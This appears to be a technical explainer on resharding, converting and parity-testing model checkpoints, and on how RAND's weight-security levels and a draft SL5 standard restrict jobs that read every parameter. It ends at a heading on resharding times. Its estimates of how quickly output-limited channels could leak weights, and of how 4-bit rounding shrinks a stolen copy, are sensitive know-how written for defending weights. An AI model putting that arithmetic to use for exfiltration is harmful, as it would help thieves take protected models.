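# Checkpoint resharding, format conversion and numerical parity testing across hardware, and whether they need raw access to model weights

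## What is a checkpoint, and which routine jobs read or rewrite all of it?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a machine-learning model. It holds the model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts to improve the model. It often also holds other data needed to resume training. Anyone with all the weights can run the model.

Three routine engineering jobs read every weight in a checkpoint. Resharding rearranges the checkpoint so that a different set of processors can load it. Format conversion rewrites it as a file for inference, the use of a trained model to answer requests. Numerical parity testing runs the same weights on two kinds of hardware or software and compares the results. AI companies have reason to guard the weights of their most capable models against theft. One possible safeguard is to have reviewed, fixed programs do these jobs, so that no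 engineer can read or copy the weights directly. Whether that is possible depends on what each job does to the weights.

### What the files contain

Models store their weights in tensors, which are arrays of numbers with a fixed shape, such as lists (one dimension) and matrices (two dimensions). *LLMTailor* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the structure of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion parameters. An embedding matrix turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, and the vectors then pass through 32 transformer layers. Each layer has matrices for attention, which combines information from different positions in the text, and for a feed-forward network, which transforms each position separately. It also has two small normalization tensors. A last matrix turns the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Some smaller models reuse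 the embedding matrix for this step instead of storing a separate output matrix.

Training changes the weights in small steps. In each step the model processes a batch of text, a loss function measures the error of its predictions, and a backward pass computes a gradient for every weight, the rate at which the loss changes when that weight changes. A program called the optimizer then updates the weights. Most language-model training uses Adam or a relative of it, whose update has the form

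$$W_{t} = W_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of the weight's gradients, $v$ a running average of their squares, and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Each weight has its own $m$ and $v$. Training programs also store the weight itself twice: a 16-bit copy for the fast multiplications, and a 32-bit master copy that receives the updates.

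Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 2 bytes per parameter for the 16-bit weights and 12 bytes for the master copy and the two averages, 14 in all. For a model with one trillion parameters, the size that NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) gives for the open-weight model Kimi K2, that comes to

$$\underbrace{2\text{ TB}}_{\text{16-bit weights}}+\underbrace{4\text{ TB}}_{\text{master copy}}+\underbrace{4\text{ TB}}_{m}+\underbrace{4\text{ TB}}_{v}=14\text{ TB}.$$

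A 16-bit inference copy contains only the parameters. For Llama 405B, NVIDIA lists about 810 GB of parameters and 4,860 GB of optimizer state, the same one-to-six ratio.

Published counts differ. *ZeRO* (2019), whose accounting later papers still follow, counts 16 bytes because it measures memory during training, which includes 2 bytes for gradients. A checkpoint can leave the gradients out because each training step computes them afresh. *Universal Checkpointing* (Lian, Jacobs and colleagues, 2024) stores only the three 32-bit numbers, or 12 bytes, since a program can regenerate the 16-bit weights from the master copy. If the optimizer keeps its two averages in 16 bits, an option in NVIDIA's software, the 14-byte total falls to 10. So 14 TB is typical for this model, but a real checkpoint could be several terabytes smaller.

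*ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) lists the remaining small items in a checkpoint: the step number, the state of the learning-rate schedule, the position in the training data and the state of the random-number generator. Resuming training requires these and the optimizer state; according to Sun and colleagues, a restart without Adam's averages can produce large spikes or noisy updates. Anyone who only wants to use the model, including a thief, needs none of this and can take just 2 of the 14 terabytes.

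### Four ways to divide a model among processors

An H100, a common NVIDIA data-center GPU, has 80 GB of memory. It takes 25 of them just to hold 2 TB of weights, and 175 to hold the full 14 TB, before any memory for the computation itself. Engineers therefore divide the model, and the rule by which they do so is the parallelism layout. Take a layer whose weights form the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&4\\5&6&7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

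and an input $x=(1,10)$, so that the layer's output is $xW=(51,62,73,84)$.

Tensor parallelism splits the matrix itself. If processor A holds the left two columns and processor B the right two, A computes $(51,62)$, B computes $(73,84)$, and they join the results end to end. If the matrix is split between the rows instead, A computes $(1,2,3,4)$, B computes $(50,60,70,80)$, and they add the two vectors.

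Pipeline parallelism keeps each matrix whole and assigns different layers to different devices. In a four-layer model, device A could hold layers 1 and 2 and pass its output to device B, which holds layers 3 and 4.

In data parallelism, each processor holds the whole model and processes a different batch of text, and then the processors combine their gradients. Storing identical copies wastes memory. ZeRO, the method in the 2019 paper, reduces this waste by dividing the optimizer state among the processors. Its later stages also divide the gradients and the weights.

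Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in these models contains many separate feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. A could hold experts 1 to 4 and B could hold experts 5 to 8. By NVIDIA's count, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 685 billion parameters and uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, but a checkpoint has to contain them all.

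Large training runs combine these methods. For Llama 3.1 405B on 1,024 GPUs, NVIDIA's *Parallelism Strategies Guide* recommends eight-way tensor parallelism and eight pipeline stages, which split the weights into 64 pieces of roughly 13 GB each. For each piece, sixteen GPUs hold identical copies and process different text, or different parts of the same long text.

At saving time each processor usually writes its own piece, called a shard, because gathering everything in one place would hold up training. In some setups, Sun and colleagues note, the weights do go into one consolidated file and only the optimizer state stays in shards. Shards carry a trap that the small matrix makes visible. Files store a matrix row by row, so after a cut between columns A's shard reads 1, 2, 5, 6 and B's reads 3, 4, 7, 8. A program that simply appends one file to the other gets

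$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&5&6\\3&4&7&8\end{pmatrix},$$

which has the right shape, the right numbers and the right sum, and belongs to a different model.

### Floating-point formats and rounding

Computers store weights as floating-point numbers, the binary counterpart of scientific notation. Each has a sign, an exponent, which sets how large or small the number can be, and a significand, which holds its leading digits. A value that falls between two representable numbers has to go to one of them, normally the nearer, and this step is rounding. For a format with $p$ significand bits, *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026), a paper on testing GPU programs, gives the standard bound: rounding turns a value $z$ into

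$$\mathrm{fl}(z)=z(1+\varepsilon),\qquad |\varepsilon|\le 2^{-p},$$

as long as $z$ lies within the format's normal range.

The table's significand bit counts come from *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) and include a leading bit that the computer does not store. The last two columns are calculated.

| Format | Significand bits | Largest relative rounding error | One trillion weights |
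|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 24 | 0.000006% | 4 TB |
| TF32 (19 bits, for multiplication inputs) | 11 | 0.05% | – |
| float16 | 11 | 0.05% | 2 TB |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 0.4% | 2 TB |
| FP8 (E4M3 variant) | 4 | 6% | 1 TB |
| FP4 (E2M1 variant) | 2 | 25% | 0.5 TB, plus scale factors |

Bfloat16, developed by Google's AI research group, keeps float32's eight exponent bits but cuts the significand from 24 bits to 8, which leaves about three decimal digits of precision. Higham's *What Is Bfloat16 Arithmetic* (2020) gives 65,280, 65,536 and 66,048 as an example of consecutive numbers in the format. Just above 1, the numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a bfloat16 weight of 1 leaves it unchanged, even if the optimizer repeats the update a thousand times. Training keeps the 32-bit master copy so that these small updates accumulate.

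Rounding a float32 weight to bfloat16 permanently loses information. The weight 0.1 becomes 0.10009765625, as do tens of thousands of nearby float32 values. Converting back to float32 preserves the rounded value exactly but cannot recover the original. Higham mentions that a converter may instead truncate the significand, cutting off the extra bits, which would turn 0.1 into 0.099609375. Float16 and bfloat16 are not interchangeable, even though both take 2 bytes. Float16 has three more significand bits, but its largest number is 65,504, while bfloat16 reaches about $3.4\times10^{38}$.

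### The three jobs

Resharding takes a checkpoint saved under one parallelism layout and splits the same tensors to fit a different one, including the optimizer state if training will continue. Wan and colleagues describe its uses at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, whose platform recorded tens of thousands of cases in six months. A training team reshards when its cluster loses faulty machines or gains new ones. A post-training team, which turns the raw model into a useful assistant, needs a new layout because it usually has fewer GPUs than the team before it. Evaluation teams load intermediate checkpoints onto separate machines to check how training is going. ByteDance's engineers used to write a script for each new situation that downloaded the checkpoint, rearranged it and uploaded a complete second one. In newer systems, each processor reads the slices it needs during loading,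 so the rearranged copy can stay in the processors' memory without being written to storage.

Format conversion usually turns a training checkpoint into files whose tensor names, shapes and number types suit an inference program, leaving out the optimizer state. A common target is the set of conventions used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts a large public collection of models. The numbers are often stored in safetensors, a file format that holds a descriptive header and raw values but no executable code. Teams convert checkpoints at release, when the team that will serve the model asks for a deployable copy. NVIDIA describes much more frequent conversion in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and training rewards the good ones. A separate inference program generates the answers, so the new weights must be put in a form it can load after every training step. Teams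 also convert in the opposite direction when they download a published model and want to train it further.

A parity test feeds the same weights and inputs to two systems, for example a GPU already in service and a new accelerator from another vendor. It produces a list of differences in intermediate results, next-token probabilities or benchmark scores, but does not create a new checkpoint. Engineers run it before they move a model to a new chip and when someone rewrites a kernel, a small program that carries out a single operation on the chip. Some differences are normal, so the test has to distinguish them from real faults. Khattak and Mikaitis point out that the matrix units in AI chips generally follow no common arithmetic standard, and that their results may differ between vendors and between generations from one vendor.

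### Rearranging, casting and computing

Underneath, the jobs consist of three kinds of operation, and each calls for its own test.

Rearranging moves numbers without changing them, so a checker can reassemble the tensors from the old and new files and require every bit to match at every position. Weaker checks miss real errors. For example, comparing only shapes or totals would not catch the scrambled matrix above.

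Casting changes the number type, for example from float32 to bfloat16. The output differs from the input by design, so a bit-for-bit comparison of the two files can't show whether the cast was correct. But each output number depends only on one input number and the rounding rule, so a second, independent program can apply the same rule to the original and check that the results match exactly. The rule has to be explicit. Otherwise, a file with truncated weights will look faulty next to one with rounded weights, even though both converters worked as designed.

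Two correct programs that do the same computation usually won't produce exactly the same results, because the order of additions affects how rounding errors accumulate and the programs may round at different points. *Beyond atol and rtol* gives the example of Liger, a collection of GPU kernels, whose normalization kernel can correctly apply its weights in either bfloat16 or float32. A parity test therefore needs a tolerance, and someone has to decide how large it should be.

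The three jobs do not correspond one-to-one with the three operations. Most resharding is rearrangement, but Lian and colleagues also handle parameters that different GPUs have updated independently, which their program has to average. Conversion often rearranges and casts in one pass. Converting to a 4-bit format also requires computation, because the numbers in each small block share a scale factor that the converter must first work out. A pipeline that applied one test per job would therefore be too strict at some steps and too lax at others.

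A program that can read every parameter can also copy every parameter, so proposed security standards forbid direct read access and cap how much data may leave the machines that hold the weights. Both rules make this work harder. Resharding scripts and format converters produce a complete new copy when they run correctly, so an alarm triggered by any write of two terabytes of weights would also go off on legitimate runs. A parity test writes little, but it needs the full model in the memory of hardware that the company may have only just begun to use. Conversion can also make theft easier by making the copy smaller. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, stores one 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, for a total of 4.5 bits per weight. Applied to the whole trillion-parameter model, it would shrink the 2 TB inference copy to about 0.56 TB.

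## What do weight-security standards demand of a job that reads every parameter?

Most of the rules that a resharding script or a converter would have to obey originate in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024), an American policy research organization. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists, and sorted protective measures into five security levels according to the attackers a system could probably stop. Level 1 would probably stop amateurs; Level 2, most professionals looking for an easy target; Level 3, criminal syndicates and disloyal employees; Level 4, the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups; and Level 5, the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

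RAND calls these lists benchmarks and says they are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. More formal versions have followed. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) defines Level 3 as 262 controls, which are adapted from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalog and which a company could put in place within six to twelve months. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group, has published a draft standard for Level 5.

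Even Level 2 affects routine work. Weights must stay on servers with encryption and access control, and nobody may copy them into "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system". A resharding script that downloads a checkpoint to whatever machine is free and uploads the resharded copy would break that rule.

### Level 3: no direct reading, even by authorized staff

At Level 3, even authorized engineers may no longer open a weight file. Everyone who works with the weights must use a software interface that makes copying harder. RAND suggests three kinds of interface, but a company's security team may reject some or add others.

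One kind is a set of functions that the security team has reviewed and found hard to abuse. For a public service, the function would accept text and return only output tokens or their scores. For fine-tuning, researchers would get one function that takes input vectors and returns the final layer's outputs, and another that takes gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Reviewers have to consider repeated calls as well as single ones, because a user could copy the whole model with a function that returns the weight at a given position by calling it once for every position. Code that accepts any loss function and reports the loss is just as unsafe, since an engineer can choose a loss whose value reveals a weight.

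Under an output limit, engineers may instead run any code they like. They upload programs and data to the server through one channel and receive results through another with a low rate limit, 400 KB an hour in RAND's example. The total output in a year should stay below a small share of the weights' size, such as 1 percent.

On an isolated network, engineers may run any code and produce unlimited output, because nothing digital leaves the room. The computers have no outside connection, their USB ports and Bluetooth are off, and security staff stop anyone from carrying storage devices in or out. RAND considers this setup promising for the most flexible work, but expensive and hard to scale.

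RAND concedes that many existing workflows fit none of these descriptions, because popular debugging and research software gives its users full access to the weights. An ordinary conversion script doesn't fit them either, since anyone who can edit it can also change where it writes the new checkpoint.

RAND also allows no more than 100 people to run arbitrary code under an output limit, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to copy the weights. Every intentional copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approval covers a fixed number of copies, which must all stay within the access-control system, and the company must monitor and record the copying.

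RAND's examples for this rule, setting up a new data center and duplicating a production model, are rare events, but resharding and conversion are routine. Wan and colleagues counted tens of thousands of resharding cases at ByteDance in six months, or more than 50 a day, and in reinforcement learning a program may convert the weights after every training step. No executive can review each of these. RAND does not specify whether a temporary copy in the processors' memory counts, or whether one approval may cover a long series of conversions, although a "pre-approved number of copies" could be read that way. It is also unclear whether starting a converter counts as the ability to make copies. If it does, the cap of 20 people means that almost nobody in a large engineering organization may start one.

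### What the output limits amount to

Take a model whose weights fill 1 TB. At RAND's example rate, the amount that can leave in a year is

$$400\ \text{KB/h}\times 8{,}760\ \text{h}\approx 3.5\ \text{GB},$$

or 0.35 percent of the weights. A thief with sole use of the channel would need about 285 years to send them all. An individual researcher could still work through such a channel. It carries about 890 bits per second, and RAND puts the most that a person can read at about 100.

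The full size of the weights also overstates how much data an attacker must send out. Models still perform decently with only 4 bits per weight, so someone inside the system could round the weights first and send the smaller copy. If the 1 TB consists of 16-bit numbers, the model has 500 billion weights and a 4-bit copy takes 250 GB. RAND adds that in a mixture-of-experts model, even a quarter of the weights might provide dangerous capabilities, which would reduce the amount needed to about 63 GB. It therefore advises companies to assume an effective size of at most a tenth of the size in memory, here 100 GB or less.

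RAND gives several example limits, and they differ more than one would expect. The table applies each to the 1 TB model. The times are for a thief who uses the whole allowance.

| Limit in RAND's text | Output per year | Time to send a 250 GB copy | Time to send 100 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3: 400 KB an hour | 3.5 GB | 71 years | 29 years |
| Level 3: one researcher with 1 GB a month | 12 GB | 21 years | 8 years |
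| Level 3: 50 such researchers together | 600 GB | 5 months | 2 months |
| Level 4: 5 percent of 1 TB a year | 50 GB | 5 years | 2 years |
| Level 5: 50 GB a month | 600 GB | 5 months | 2 months |

The monthly quota protects well against a single disloyal researcher but poorly against an attacker who has taken over all 50 accounts. It also conflicts with RAND's example of 1 percent a year, which one researcher exceeds alone. To follow the report, a company would have to limit the total across all accounts and base that limit on the 4-bit size or less. At 5 percent of 250 GB a year, or 12.5 GB, a thief would need 20 years to send the 4-bit copy. Level 5 allows a fixed 50 GB a month, which looks generous for a model this small, but it also includes the Level 4 limit on network connections and requires several people to approve anything that leaves on paper or a drive.

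### Level 4: hardware limits and signed code

The Level 3 limit applies only to engineers who run their own code. At Level 4, the limit covers every continuous connection between the protected setup and the outside world. Hardware such as low-bandwidth cables enforces it, so an attacker who controls the software still can't raise it. RAND gives 5 percent a year as an example and calls for more research on where to set the threshold.

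For the 1 TB model, 50 GB a year is about 1.6 KB per second. At roughly four bytes of English text per token, that allows about 400 tokens per second across all users of the setup, which is very little for a public service. A company may run several protected setups, but each holds another copy of the weights.

Level 4 also restricts which programs may access the weights. These programs should run under confidential computing, in which the processor isolates a program and its memory from the rest of the machine. The weights stay encrypted under a key that never leaves this protected environment, and only prespecified, audited and signed code runs there. RAND describes this code as decrypting the weights, running inference and outputting the model's response. It can't output the weights, the key or anything else that the model did not produce.

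Read literally, this description rules out all three jobs. Converters and resharding programs output weights, and parity tests report intermediate results that never appear in a response. RAND evidently had a production service in mind. A conversion program could re-encrypt its output before writing it to storage, so that no readable weights leave the environment, but the report doesn't provide for that. It also requires connections across the outer boundary to go through special hardware that accepts only requests for inference and, if necessary, training or fine-tuning.

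Any change to the weight interface's code must wait at least 24 hours between proposal and approval. Otherwise, an attacker who controls several employees' computers could propose a malicious change at night and approve it before anyone wakes up. The delay also applies to bug fixes, so if an engineer finds on Monday morning that a converter gives one tensor the wrong name, the corrected version can't run before Tuesday.

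Level 4 also allows only reviewed applications to run on devices with access to the weights. RAND expects that popular machine-learning platforms would fail a strict review because they depend on so many other packages, so a company would have to secure them at great effort or write its own replacements. Level 4 requires hardware audits as well, and RAND names GPUs and network cards as a particularly large gap. The audit requirement affects parity tests of a new chip most. The chip's vendor also can't send engineers to help at the machine, because no third party may have access to the weights or enter the protected setup.

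### Level 5 and the weight enclave

RAND's Level 5 keeps the weights either on a completely isolated network or in a new kind of hardware security module. Existing modules hold cryptographic keys, which they use on request but have no function for revealing. RAND would like a version for whole models that performs inference and fine-tuning, "but nothing more". No such device exists. Since it would not perform conversion, engineers would have to produce the final inference file on the isolated network and load it into the module there. RAND does not specify whether modules may copy weights to one another. In 2024, it judged that no one could yet achieve Level 5.

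The task force's draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), allows more room for engineering work. Version 0.1, published in March 2026 as a supplement to NIST's catalog of controls, starts with the measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The design has two zones. The outer zone, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any external network, and researchers can try out new code there. Inside it are weight enclaves, isolated subnetworks for every system that needs direct access to a protected model. Training, inference, fine-tuning and the study of a model's internals take place in the enclaves, along with "other operations requiring direct weight access". Resharding, conversion and parity testing easily fit that description.

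An enclave runs only code that the company has tested and signed. Engineers can't open an interactive session and type commands, which is how many of them would normally investigate a failed conversion. The rule also covers the compiled operations that run on each AI chip, and the chip itself has to check their signatures. So a rewritten kernel needs a signature before anyone can compare its results with the old kernel's on the real weights.

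Hardware restricts the traffic that leaves an enclave, as at RAND's Level 4. Thiergart and colleagues set no numerical limit and list the threshold among their open questions. They suggest ways to work within a tight limit, such as processing results inside the enclave and sending out only summaries. They say the method assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that legitimately have to cross the boundary. RAND similarly warns that limiting the rate may stop working if small models become dangerous.

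Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network link may connect two enclaves directly. Anything too large for the outbound limit, including any complete set of weights, must travel on encrypted physical media under guard. RAND's rule is stricter, since ordinary media leaving its isolated network may hold at most a hundredth of the full weights, and a complete copy may leave only inside the special module.

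The ban on links is a minor inconvenience for a release that happens a few times a year. For the trillion-parameter model of the previous section, staff would carry 2 TB of inference weights, or 14 TB if the other site has to resume training. The ban is a serious obstacle when one building trains a model by reinforcement learning while another generates the answers, because someone would have to carry new weights across after every update. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that training across several sites may be infeasible under this rule, and suggest one daily exchange on physical media as a speculative alternative.

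The draft requires two authorized people to approve any privileged operation. If the operation is on weights, at least one of them must come from the most strictly vetted of five staff tiers. Each company decides which operations count as privileged, so it could require two approvals for every converter run or only for changes to the converter's code.

### Where the experts disagree

RAND's interviewees largely agreed on Levels 1 and 2 and argued over details at Level 3. They disagreed fundamentally about Levels 4 and 5. Some thought the Level 3 measures would keep out every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The most contested measures were those that would reduce productivity.

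Experts had what RAND calls a "heated debate" about limits on output. Some considered the limits extremely useful and compatible with nearly all legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and said they would severely harm that work. Both views of the effect on legitimate work can be right, depending on the use. A limit of 1.6 KB per second would immediately constrain a public service or a research group that exports large results, but it would not affect a resharding job that both reads and writes inside the boundary.

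Some experts insisted that the weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others saw such a cut as unnecessary, unjustified or impossible. RAND argues that better interfaces ease the conflict, because a person who can only start an approved function poses less risk than one who can read the files. This argument favors fixed pipelines for the three jobs, though RAND does not mention them. The argument holds only if the function is hard to abuse, which the interviews did not test.

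Confidential computing had overwhelming support as a strategic next step, but in mid-2024 RAND said it was not ready for production and noted that GPU versions lacked protection against physical attack. Two years later, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in commercial AI chips.

### How far developers have adopted the rules

Companies helped shape both texts. RAND interviewed 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. Thiergart and colleagues thank the head of information security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, but say this does not imply that either endorses the contents.

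RAND reports that many organizations had already implemented many of the measures by 2024, especially at the lower levels. The SL5 Task Force's project page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, states that current best practice at frontier developers falls short of Level 5. The group expects that AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches that level on the present course. It wants companies to be able to switch to Level 5 within months of deciding to do so, which implies that they have not yet decided. These sources don't show which individual rules a given company follows, such as a ban on direct reading or a cap on output.

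From January 1, 2027, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorized access, as Nee explains in *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, would go further by having the federal government treat weight security as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision.

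### A rewrite inside the boundary and a copy that leaves it

For the three jobs, much depends on whether the weights cross the edge of the protected setup. The table sorts the main rules accordingly.

| Rule | Rewrite that stays inside | Copy that leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No direct reading by people (RAND, Level 3) | Applies | Applies |
| Approval by several people for each full copy (RAND, Level 3) | Applies to a new stored copy; unclear for a temporary one | Applies |
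| Audited and signed code only (RAND, Level 4; Thiergart and colleagues) | Applies | Applies to the program that prepares the copy |
| 24-hour delay on changes to interface code (RAND, Level 4) | Applies | Applies |
| Hardware limit on output (RAND, Level 4; Thiergart and colleagues) | Does not apply | Rules out a network transfer |
| Encrypted physical media (Thiergart and colleagues) | Does not apply | Required |

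The output rules therefore don't restrict writing 14 TB from one set of machines to another in the same enclave, but they do restrict the report that an engineer sees afterwards. If a parity test exports a 4-byte score for every token in a 100,000-token vocabulary, the scores for a single position in the text take up 400 KB, a full hour's allowance in RAND's Level 3 example. A program that compares the two systems inside the enclave and exports only the largest difference needs to send out just a few bytes.

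All this assumes that the security boundary encloses every processor that holds a piece of the old layout or the new one. RAND allows a protected setup to be anything from a single device to a whole data center. If the boundary enclosed only one device, the output limit would throttle the exchange of shards between machines, and a model that fills hundreds of GPUs could neither run nor reshard. In a parity test, the boundary also has to enclose both systems being compared, so a company that wants to try its real weights on a new accelerator has to put the accelerator inside the boundary.

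## How is a checkpoint moved from one parallelism layout to another?

Resharding can happen entirely inside the protected setup, so the main security questions are what the resharding program reads and what it leaves behind. Most of the job is bookkeeping, in which the program finds the saved file that holds each piece of each tensor, determines which pieces each new processor needs, and copies the parts that overlap. It can usually plan these steps from the tensors' names and shapes, without reading the weights.

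### Matching saved shards to new ones

When saving a checkpoint, each processor records where its shard belongs in the full tensor. ByteCheckpoint, the system that Wan and colleagues built at ByteDance, stores the tensor's name and the shard's starting offset and length along each dimension. It also stores the shard's byte position in its file. One index file holds these entries for all shards, while the weights stay in separate files. The offsets and lengths describe places in the full tensor, so they remain valid when the number of processors changes.

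Take a matrix with 12 columns, numbered 0 to 11, which four processors saved in shards of three columns each. Now three processors have to load it and hold four columns each. Suppose a saved shard starts at column $a$ and has $\ell$ columns, and a new shard starts at column $b$ and has $m$ columns. They share the columns from

$$\max(a,b)\quad\text{up to, but not including,}\quad\min(a+\ell,\;b+m).$$

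If the first number is not smaller than the second, they share nothing.

The second new processor needs columns 4 to 7, so $b=4$ and $m=4$. For the saved shard that starts at column 3, the formula gives $\max(3,4)=4$ and $\min(6,8)=6$, which means columns 4 and 5. For the shard that starts at column 6 it gives 6 and 8, which means columns 6 and 7. The other two shards contribute nothing. The complete plan looks like this:

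| New processor | Needs | From shard 0–2 | From shard 3–5 | From shard 6–8 | From shard 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–3 | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | – | – |
| 2 | 4–7 | – | 4, 5 | 6, 7 | – |
| 3 | 8–11 | – | – | 8 | 9, 10, 11 |

Every column appears exactly once, and a program can check this before copying anything. If the layout also splits the rows, the program applies the formula to rows and columns separately and copies the rectangle where the row and column ranges intersect.

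Because files store a matrix row by row, a loader must also work out which bytes hold the columns it needs. Suppose a matrix has two rows of 2-byte numbers, and a shard holds columns 3 to 5. The first row fills bytes 0 to 5 of the shard and the second fills bytes 6 to 11, so columns 4 and 5 are in bytes 2 to 5 and 8 to 11. A loader can read just those two ranges, or read the whole shard and discard the rest. ByteCheckpoint downloads files that contain the tensors it needs into a machine's shared memory, so the machine may briefly hold more of the model than its processors will keep.

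On a large cluster, every processor reads the index and lists its own overlaps. A coordinator collects the lists, removes duplicate reads and sends back the final versions. Data parallelism creates duplicates because several processors need the same piece. Each reads a share of that piece from storage and passes it to the others over the links between GPUs. After copying, the processors wait for one another so that one failed machine can't leave the model half loaded.

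ByteCheckpoint took 62 seconds to plan a save for a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs. The plan stays the same as long as the layout does, so the system computes it once per training session and reuses it.

### Tensors that do not split into neat blocks

The formula assumes that every shard is a rectangular block, but shards of optimizer state often have another shape. Under ZeRO, the training program can lay out the numbers from many tensors in one long line and cut the line into equal parts. A cut may then fall in the middle of a tensor, or even in the middle of a row. Wan and colleagues give the example of a tensor with three rows and two columns on two processors:

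$$\begin{pmatrix}b_1&b_2\\b_3&b_4\\b_5&b_6\end{pmatrix}\;\longrightarrow\;(b_1,b_2,b_3)\ \text{ and }\ (b_4,b_5,b_6).$$

The first piece consists of one full row and half of the next, so a single pair of offsets and lengths can't describe it. ByteCheckpoint records it as two blocks, the row $(b_1,b_2)$ and the single number $b_3$. For a matrix of any size, a piece needs at most three blocks, which hold the end of one row, the complete rows after it, and the start of the next row.

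PyTorch, the most common software library for training models, includes a tool called Distributed Checkpoint (DCP). In the setup that Wan and colleagues tested, PyTorch's version of ZeRO avoided the problem by gathering every tensor from all the processors before DCP saved it. The gathering took 4.12 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs and 5.84 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model on 64. Splitting the pieces into blocks instead took about 0.2 seconds in both cases.

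Splitting a tensor into equal parts may also require padding, which is filler added to the end of the tensor. Lian and colleagues describe a tensor of 1,024 numbers shared by three processors. The training program extends it to 1,026 so that each processor can hold 342. If two processors load the tensor later, each should get 512 numbers. A resharding program that did not remove the padding would give them 513 each, and the second processor's last two would be filler.

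Attention layers cause a different problem. They use three matrices, which produce vectors called queries, keys and values, and many programs stack the three into one tall matrix. In grouped-query attention, a common design, the query part is larger than the other two. Tensor parallelism cuts each part separately. With four query rows, two key rows and two value rows, two processors would hold

$$A:\;q_1,q_2,k_1,v_1\qquad B:\;q_3,q_4,k_2,v_2.$$

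Appending B's rows to A's puts $k_1$ and $v_1$ between the queries. The result has the correct shape and contains every number, but the model would use some of its keys and values as queries. Restoring the right order requires the size of each part, which can't be worked out from the total of eight rows.

Mixture-of-experts layers have the same difficulty when a model stacks all of a layer's experts in one matrix and tensor parallelism splits each expert across processors. Each processor's shard then contains rows from widely separated places in the full matrix. Lian and colleagues handle both cases with a rule for non-consecutive shards that uses the sizes of the parts.

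Expert parallelism keeps each expert whole, which makes copying easier but restricts the choice of layouts. According to the guide to DeepSpeed, an open-source training library that began at Microsoft, a checkpoint with eight experts per layer can load with the experts divided among 1, 2, 4 or 8 processors, but not 3. The overlap formula would allow groups of 3, 3 and 2, but the software that runs the layers requires equal groups.

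With pipeline parallelism, the difficulty is keeping track of which device holds which layer. Some training programs reduce idle time by giving each device layers from different parts of the model, such as layers 1 and 3 on one device and layers 2 and 4 on another. If the checkpoint identifies layers only by device, a program that joins the files in sequence will put the layers in the wrong order. Lian and colleagues avoid this by storing every tensor under its own name. In models that reuse the embedding matrix as the output matrix, the first and last pipeline stages may each hold a copy of it, and the resharding program has to treat the two copies as one tensor.

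A run that continues training also has to keep its place in the data. Each data-parallel group holds a buffer of text that it has read but not yet used. When the number of groups changes, ByteCheckpoint splits or merges these buffers so that the run does not skip or repeat text.

### Scripts, a universal format and resharding at load time

ByteDance's earlier offline scripts required the user to enter the old and new layouts in a command, for example to change from 8-way to 4-way tensor parallelism and from 12 pipeline stages to 8. Each script needed separate code for each combination of model component and layout, and the longest ran to 3,193 lines. The jobs took an average of 31 minutes for resuming training, 11 minutes for moving between training stages and 10 minutes for evaluation, and the team couldn't start that work until the script had finished. Each converted checkpoint worked with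 only one layout, so the extra copies also filled up storage.

Universal Checkpointing, the method of Lian and colleagues, converts every checkpoint into a common format that doesn't depend on the parallelism layout. Ten layouts then need 20 converters, ten that write the common format and ten that read it, instead of the 90 needed to convert directly between every pair.

To convert a checkpoint, many workers read the saved shards in parallel and extract the fragments of each tensor. They then send all fragments of a tensor to the same worker, which joins them according to a pattern and removes any padding. For instance, it keeps one copy of a replicated tensor and puts the pieces of a divided one end to end. Each tensor ends up in three files of 32-bit values, one for the weights and two for Adam's averages. When training resumes, each processor loads its share of these files, and the loader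 adds padding where the new layout requires it.

In DeepSpeed's version, a user runs a script that reads the checkpoint from an input folder and writes the universal checkpoint to an output folder. For a model with a trillion parameters, at 12 bytes each, this copy takes another 12 TB on disk. Unlike the output of ByteDance's old scripts, it works for many later layouts, so a team needs only one.

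ByteCheckpoint and DCP match old shards to new ones while the model loads, as in the 12-column example. The distributed checkpoints of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, work the same way. The run writes nothing to disk until it saves its next regular checkpoint.

| Design | Examples | Extra full copy on disk |
|---|---|---|
| Offline script | ByteDance's earlier scripts | Yes, one for each new layout |
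| Universal format | Universal Checkpointing in DeepSpeed | Yes, one for many layouts |
| Resharding at load time | ByteCheckpoint, PyTorch DCP, Megatron Core | No |

The last column matters for RAND's approval rule because resharding at load time creates no new stored copy that needs approval, although the weights pass through the memory of more machines.

### How long resharding takes

Lian and colleagues timed each stage of their method on models of different sizes. All times are in minutes.

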